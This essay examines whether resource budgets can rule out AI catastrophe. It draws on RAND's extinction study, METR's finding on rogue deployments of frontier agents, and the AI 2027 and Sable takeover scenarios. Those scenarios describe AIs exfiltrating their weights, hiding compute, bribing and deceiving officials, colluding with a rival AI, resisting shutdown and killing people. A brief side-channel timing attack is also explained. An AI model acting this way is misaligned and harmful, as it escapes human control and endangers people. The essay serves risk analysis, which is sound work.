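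Zhang and colleagues used two neural networks to avoid most of the slow calculation. The first uses the positions of the atoms to predict the matrix that describes the electrons. Standard software then solves the matrix for the electrons' energies, and the second network predicts how much GW would change each one. The researchers trained the first network on structures with at most 180 atoms and the second on GW calculations for crystals with fewer than 40 atoms in each repeating unit, so they never ran the slow methods on the large cluster.

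The table exaggerates the improvement, because titotal's figures were illustrative and conventional GW programs can now also handle tens of thousands of atoms on the largest supercomputers. The new method covers only six elements, and its errors were much larger for defects in diamond than for ordinary crystals. Because it imitates GW, it keeps GW's errors and doesn't provide the 1% accuracy titotal asked for.

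Other researchers have worked on speed and accuracy separately. Takano, Kotani and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting QSGW Band Gaps*, used results from LDA to predict those of a more accurate form of GW that takes more computation, after running that form on 1,516 materials. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, improved accuracy by training a network on about 400,000 precise energy differences and using it to replace the part of a standard method that physicists have to approximate. On a large set of chemistry problems, its average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of the best methods in a class that takes more computation. Chemists usually need errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole to predict experiments reliably.

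This shows that titotal's running times were engineering limits set by the methods of 2023, though it does not make Yudkowsky's plan feasible. One of those running times fell by many orders of magnitude in three years. The exponential growth in computation for the full equation also comes from one particular method, and an AI that needs only a good enough answer can use another.

### A circuit that became a radio

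A search process can find unlisted routes without being intelligent. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, tested each circuit and bred new ones from the best. The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing.

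Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily themselves. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks serving as an aerial. These signals stayed stable enough during the two-thousandths of a second that the test measured. Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, because evolution couldn't get started otherwise, and this inadvertently encouraged such circuits.

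Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. Some from earlier experiments stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers ran a simulation that included all the stray electrical effects they expected, but it did not oscillate.

An inventory of the experiment would have listed ten transistors and no radio. Bird and Layzell argue that simulations can't produce this kind of surprise, because the programmer decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A forecaster's list of routes has the same weakness. But the circuits still obeyed the laws of physics, and their unsteady signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts. Many of the circuits were also fragile. Replacing the transistors in a working oscillator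 with nominally identical ones could change its frequency by 30%.

### Side channels

Computer security has a deliberate version of the same problem. A side channel is a physical effect, such as running time, power use, radio emissions or sound, that reveals something about a secret inside a device. The mathematical attacks described earlier exploit a cipher's design, but a side-channel attack can work on a device whose cipher has no known flaw, because the analysis of the cipher covers only its inputs and outputs.

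A lock with a ten-character password made of digits and lower-case letters has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords. If the lock checks the characters from left to right and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. Someone who can time it precisely can then find the characters one by one, in at most 360 guesses.

The timing adds steps leading up to the lone peak in Arbital's landscape. The search was hopeless only because a nearly correct guess looked the same as any other, and on the real device the timing distinguishes them. Designers can make the check take the same time for every guess, but they have to know about a leak before they can close it.

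### Chaos

So far these cases favour the opponent, but more intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with an error *e* stays within a tolerable error *L* for about

d × log₂(L/e)

days. With a doubling time of one day, a forecaster who starts with an error a thousandth of the tolerable size gets ten days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only another ten.

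Heninger and Johnson use the weather as an example. After about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than the historical averages for the time of year. Better instruments and models can extend that period, but quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from measuring the starting state perfectly. So even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster can't predict the details beyond some horizon, although it may be able to predict averages.

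Readers objected that an agent often doesn't need prediction. People cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. One reader added that tiny pushes can steer a chaotic system. Another replied that steering requires continual correction and becomes very hard if other people are also reacting. The need for continual correction agrees with Touchette and Lloyd's result that a controller needs a steady supply of information to stabilize an unstable process.

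Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a long plan that has to run without correction, such as a secret attack that must work everywhere at once, but less of an obstacle to an agent that can watch and adjust. Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also make people harder to manipulate, since single nerve cells can behave chaotically. But nobody knows whether whole brains do, and people already manipulate each other without predicting anyone's thoughts days ahead.

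### Limits that cover unlisted routes

A well-known puzzle shows how to rule out every option without listing any. Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. This is true even for a superintelligence, provided it can't cut the dominoes.

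Conservation of energy and the speed of light constrain every process, including those nobody has invented. So does a basic result of information theory, that no amount of reasoning can extract more information about a secret than the evidence contains. Titotal gave the example of a password that was the name of a childhood cat, named by a previous owner. If nothing an AI has seen depends on that owner's choice, it can only guess from common cat names.

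| Limit | What it rules out by any route | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Getting a reply from the Moon within two seconds | Placing a machine there that acts by itself |
| Conservation of energy | Using more energy than all available stores and supplies provide | Setting off a store that belongs to someone else |
| Information in the evidence | Doing better than chance at a secret unrelated to it | Finding other evidence, or not needing the secret |
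| Chaos | Predicting details beyond the horizon | Correcting course along the way |

These limits are firm only for outcomes measured in the limited quantity. A data centre with a single power supply can't use more energy than that supply delivers, whatever its AI invents. But a forecaster can infer little from this about how much damage the AI can do, because a match can start a forest fire with almost no energy.

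Other limits apply to unlisted routes only within a narrower class. Landauer's principle applies to every computer that erases information but not to reversible ones. A shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium blocks every practical design for a nuclear weapon, including designs nobody has drawn, but it doesn't block other weapons. The running time of the best known algorithm and the number of robots in a warehouse limit only the methods and machines that the forecaster counted.

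Yudkowsky's argument also raises the possibility that our physical laws are wrong, since people in the 10th century had no idea which laws the 20th would use. Arbital offers weak evidence against one such surprise, faster-than-light travel, which would make it even harder to explain why no aliens have reached Earth. A medieval scholar would have been wrong to say that no machine could make a house cooler than the air outside, but right to say that the heat had to go somewhere, and could not have tested either claim properly. Physicists have since tested conservation of energy in a vast range of conditions. The discovery of radioactivity, which discredited Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, added a source of energy without breaking the law.

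## Takeover and extinction scenarios as resource budgets

Extinction should be the easiest AI disaster to rule out by counting resources, because it requires an attacker to reach more people in more places than any other outcome does. In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, tried to rule it out this way in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

### RAND's three sums

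Vermeer explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would disprove this, so they looked for one in nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. For each, they compared what exists, or what someone could make, with what it would take to kill everyone, without considering whether an AI would want to do so.

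Nine countries have just over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team judged that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The number of warheads is an inventory limit, and outsiders know it fairly well. The amount needed to cause extinction is much less certain. The meteor's ash was evidently enough to wipe out the dinosaurs, but less might have been enough, so the comparison doesn't give a minimum for dinosaurs, let alone for people. The inventory can also change, and in the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

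The team calculated that a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Reducing the survivors to 4,000 would mean killing all but one in 200 of them, and they would be the hardest people to reach because communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to hunt them down after most of the people who kept its data centres running had died. The team still could not rule this scenario out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report's verdicts.

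The team thought people would survive if ordinary climate change accelerated, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they were unsure what an AI would contribute. A shortage of materials offers little protection here. People would have to notice the production and stop it, and comparing tonnages can't show whether they would.

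The study concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits, but supports research on making it safe.

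The findings are more mixed than the magazine's subtitle, which says that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". The team thought one threat would probably not cause extinction, could not decide about another, and found that a third might. The team also acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. A finding that nuclear weapons alone would not cause extinction therefore doesn't rule out extinction from a larger attack that includes them.

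### What changes if people lose control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, objected in a published reply that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods, which is the familiar objection about incomplete lists. It also argued that RAND had the order of events wrong, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The same proportion of today's world population is about a million people.

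Once an AI was in control, the reply continued, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any period. A budget based on today's weapons and factories would no longer apply. An AI with enough time might not need weapons. A population of eight billion that shrank by 2% a year would fall to about 4,000 in a little over 700 years.

The Rotterdam death toll greatly understates what the conquest took because it doesn't measure the resource that mattered, an army. German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and were already in part of the city, and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities. German control also ended after five years, when the Allies won the war.

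Some readers of the reply defended RAND. One said the reply had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods that might cause extinction, and losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons more destructive. The same reader thought that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools, so RAND's critics should begin by naming a strategy that would work. A defender of the reply answered that whoever controls a population can order some people to make weapons or kill others, and that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

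This criticism doesn't affect RAND's calculation for nuclear weapons, which concerns a fixed number of warheads. RAND's reassurance that survivors could rebuild the species is weaker, because an AI in control might prevent them. But unlimited time is useful to an AI only if it stays in control, and that takes electricity, working machines and either obedient people or robots to replace them. A long period also gives people more chances to rebel. The critics have therefore replaced the budget for killing everyone with a budget for gaining and keeping control, which they don't estimate in their reply.

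### Four outcomes with different requirements

Public estimates of AI risk often combine these outcomes. Many researchers quote a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who give the same number may therefore be predicting different outcomes, and evidence against one prediction may not affect the other.

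A resource forecast has to specify the outcome, because different outcomes require different resources. The table lists four outcomes and the minimum resources each seems to require.

| Outcome | What it requires | A rough measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Killing almost everyone and preventing any survivors from recovering | More than 12,000 warheads, if RAND is right |
| Lasting loss of control | Enough force, support or dependence to stop people taking power back | Unknown, and possibly no deaths |
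| Mass casualties | One very destructive weapon, or the failure of a vital system | One bomb, as at Hiroshima |
| An AI surviving outside its developer's control | Hardware for one copy that nobody switches off | Two H100s for the example model in the chip calculations |

Causing mass casualties would take about four orders of magnitude fewer warheads than causing extinction. The world's whole arsenal may be too small to kill everyone, but a single bomb killed tens of thousands of people in 1945. One reader of the reply to RAND suggested asking sceptics how many people an AI could kill at most. The question is useful because anyone who gives a number above zero has accepted that resource limits leave some serious harm possible.

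Loss of control is harder to place on the same scale. An AI might gain power through a war that kills millions, or because people gradually give it control of their companies, armies and governments. A shortage of weapons limits only the first route.

An AI needs so little hardware to survive outside its developer's control that counting chips barely helps rule it out, and other obstacles matter more. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. It found that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission). It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected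 more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Those agents were already running on company hardware, so they didn't need to acquire any to start. They were limited by their lack of skill at strategy and stealth, and by the company's power to investigate them and shut them down. METR's finding could become outdated with the next model, as could the inability arguments that developers use in safety cases.

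Shutting down an AI that has spread around the world could be much harder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme responses that a government might carry out quickly and alone, including shutting down the global internet, deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The internet shutdown and the pulse would also deprive people of equipment or communications they depend on. An AI may therefore survive on hardware that people could destroy, if destroying it would do them too much harm.

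*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants, playing senior American security officials, decided how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND doubted that AI could easily kill everyone, but it also prepares for much less extreme outcomes.

### The budget in AI 2027

Detailed takeover scenarios are useful here because they have to specify the AI's resources. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how systems built by a fictional American company, OpenBrain, gradually take over the world.

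The first resource is computing power, which OpenBrain provides. In September 2027 the company has a fifth of the world's compute and runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, which is equivalent to the labour of roughly 15 million researchers. Yet this work makes progress in AI methods only about 50 times faster, because OpenBrain lacks the compute to run the experiments its researchers would like.

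By December 2027, Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to it and could plausibly attempt a coup. Agent-5 decides not to, because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead it gains the trust of officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. Governments set up special zones for new factories, investors put in trillions of dollars, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the leading American and Chinese systems arrange to be replaced by a joint successor that secretly serves them both. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then uses drones to kill the survivors.

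Production of humanoid robots is far below that level but growing fast. By Counterpoint Research's count, manufacturers shipped about 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 5,300 a month. If monthly shipments kept doubling every five months, they would reach a million in autumn 2029, less than a year later than in the story. This is only a rough check, because the story's robots don't have to be humanoids and a superintelligence directs the factories. It suggests that the story's number isn't absurd, provided that growth continues and the robots become useful workers.

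In the story, the AI also has roughly enough robots to do without people. If production starts at a million a month and doubles every year, the factories make about 32 million robots between the end of 2028 and mid-2030. Cotra guessed that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. In AI 2027's own short version of the ending, the AI waits until people have built "a sufficient number of robots" before it attacks.

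An inspector who counted Agent-5's robots in December 2027 could have correctly concluded that it was unable to survive without people. But governments and investors were paying for more robots, so that conclusion would have been out of date within about two and a half years, and the AI never had to overcome the shortage in secret.

### The budget in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book gives the AI much less hardware, especially after it escapes. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs a new model, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to solve math problems. The book estimates that Sable has more than a trillion thoughts in that time, as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document about a video version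 of the story. If each thought were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

Sable uses part of the run to plan. After Galvanic releases it to customers, it steals the eight-terabyte file of its own weights and gains access to 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity. At 80 gigabytes per H100, one copy of the weights would fill 100 chips, so the cluster could hold at most 20 copies. At $18 a day per chip, it would cost about $36,000 a day. It would draw around two megawatts, well below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. Researchers could not expect to trace about a million leading chips, which would be enough for 500 such clusters.

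A limit on outgoing data would be a bigger obstacle. Sending eight terabytes takes about two years at one megabit per second and about a week at 100 megabits per second, though compression could shorten either time. The book also mentions other ways to get the data out, such as working through corporate spies or hiding it in legitimate transfers.

From then on, Sable depends mainly on people and money. It earns wages as a remote freelancer, runs scams, bribes researchers and makes friends with isolated people. It also causes a pandemic. Governments need AI to develop treatments, so they devote every GPU in the world to a smaller sibling model of Sable. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and robots begin to replace the missing workers. As in AI 2027, people hand over far more hardware than the AI could have stolen.

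The final stage relies on much less certain assumptions. Three years after its creation, Sable learns to redesign itself and becomes a superintelligence. Within about a week, it develops microscopic factories that can copy themselves in perhaps as little as an hour. These resemble the technology that titotal doubted anyone could design with so few experiments. As the factories build fusion reactors, their waste heat boils the oceans.

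On the scale that Lenstra and colleagues used for ciphers, boiling all the water on Earth takes about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, or nearly five million years of the world's current electricity production. To release that much heat in a single year, power production would have to double about 22 times, which would take 22 years at one doubling a year but less than a day at one an hour. The energy requirement is therefore of little use for predicting when the oceans would boil without a known limit on how fast the machines reproduce.

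This ending also conflicts with the first item on RAND's list of what an AI would need, which is the intent to cause extinction. Sable doesn't have to want people to die, since the heat could kill them as a side effect. RAND found that extinction required intent in the three cases it studied, which did not include an industry large enough to boil the oceans.

The table sets both stories against the four conditions for a confident resource forecast.

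| Condition | AI 2027 | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings are known | Mostly, because companies and governments build the data centres and factories openly | No, because Sable hides its cluster and its human helpers |
| The requirement has a firm floor | No, because nobody knows how few robots would be enough | No, because its helpers and designs could replace hardware |
| Every route is covered | No, because the AI can use politics, the military or robots | No, because the authors say Sable's methods are only examples |
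| Holdings cannot grow enough in time | No, because governments and investors pay for more robots | No, because Sable can steal, earn and persuade people to hand over more |

A forecast based only on what the AI has at the start would fail in both stories. But the events are invented, so the stories can't show how likely such growth is. One reviewer of the book objected that Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape overnight. If real systems improved more gradually, people would have a better chance of noticing that their estimates were out of date. AI in Context changed some of Sable's more unusual features to make it more like existing models, and argued that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough.

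Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending of their Sable story is a prediction. Showing that Sable could not get 2,000 GPUs, for example, would therefore not change their conclusion. Refuting it with a resource limit would require a limit that applies to every way an AI might win.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such scenarios overemphasize intelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that what matters is how much power a technology gives, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. A brilliant system with no money, machines or authority would have very little power.

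In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish considers the central disagreement to be whether a more capable AI will almost inevitably become more powerful. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume it will. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. On their view, limiting an AI's resources could remain useful even if nobody can stop it becoming more intelligent.

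In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the OpenBrain story, replies that it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that calculations of what "it can't possibly do" no longer matter. This answers forecasts based on an AI's lack of skill better than it answers those based on a lack of robots or electricity.

AI 2027 includes those shortages in its scenario. In December 2027, Agent-5 is already far better at AI research than any person, but it still fears being switched off. It needs more than two further years, and millions of robots, before its successor can safely kill everyone. The AI's intelligence helps it persuade people to remove the physical limit, but doesn't remove that limit by itself.

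AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already want to beat China, companies already want to make money, and the AI offers to help with both. Dkalish also expects profit and the rivalry between the two countries to speed up AI adoption. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore largely about how governments and companies would behave under pressure, and we can't learn that by counting chips or robots.

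It also matters whether people can take back the resources an AI uses. In a comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario that builds on the OpenBrain story, one reader suggested that AIs would control resources directly once they had enough military power to stop others from taking them. Until then, people could still withdraw much of what an AI uses. Another critic of takeover scenarios pointed out that governments could freeze an AI's money and blockade any territory it held. The critic added that even Vladimir Putin, with the resources of a whole state, has trouble imposing his will.

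A forecaster could therefore count the resources an AI can use separately from those it could keep if people tried to take them away. In December 2027, OpenBrain's AI can use the company's data centres but could keep almost none of them. However, the more people rely on an AI, the more they lose by withdrawing its resources. The off switch would still work, but fewer of the people in charge of it would be willing to use it. Within months, senior officials in the story would find losing Agent-5 as disabling as having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend.
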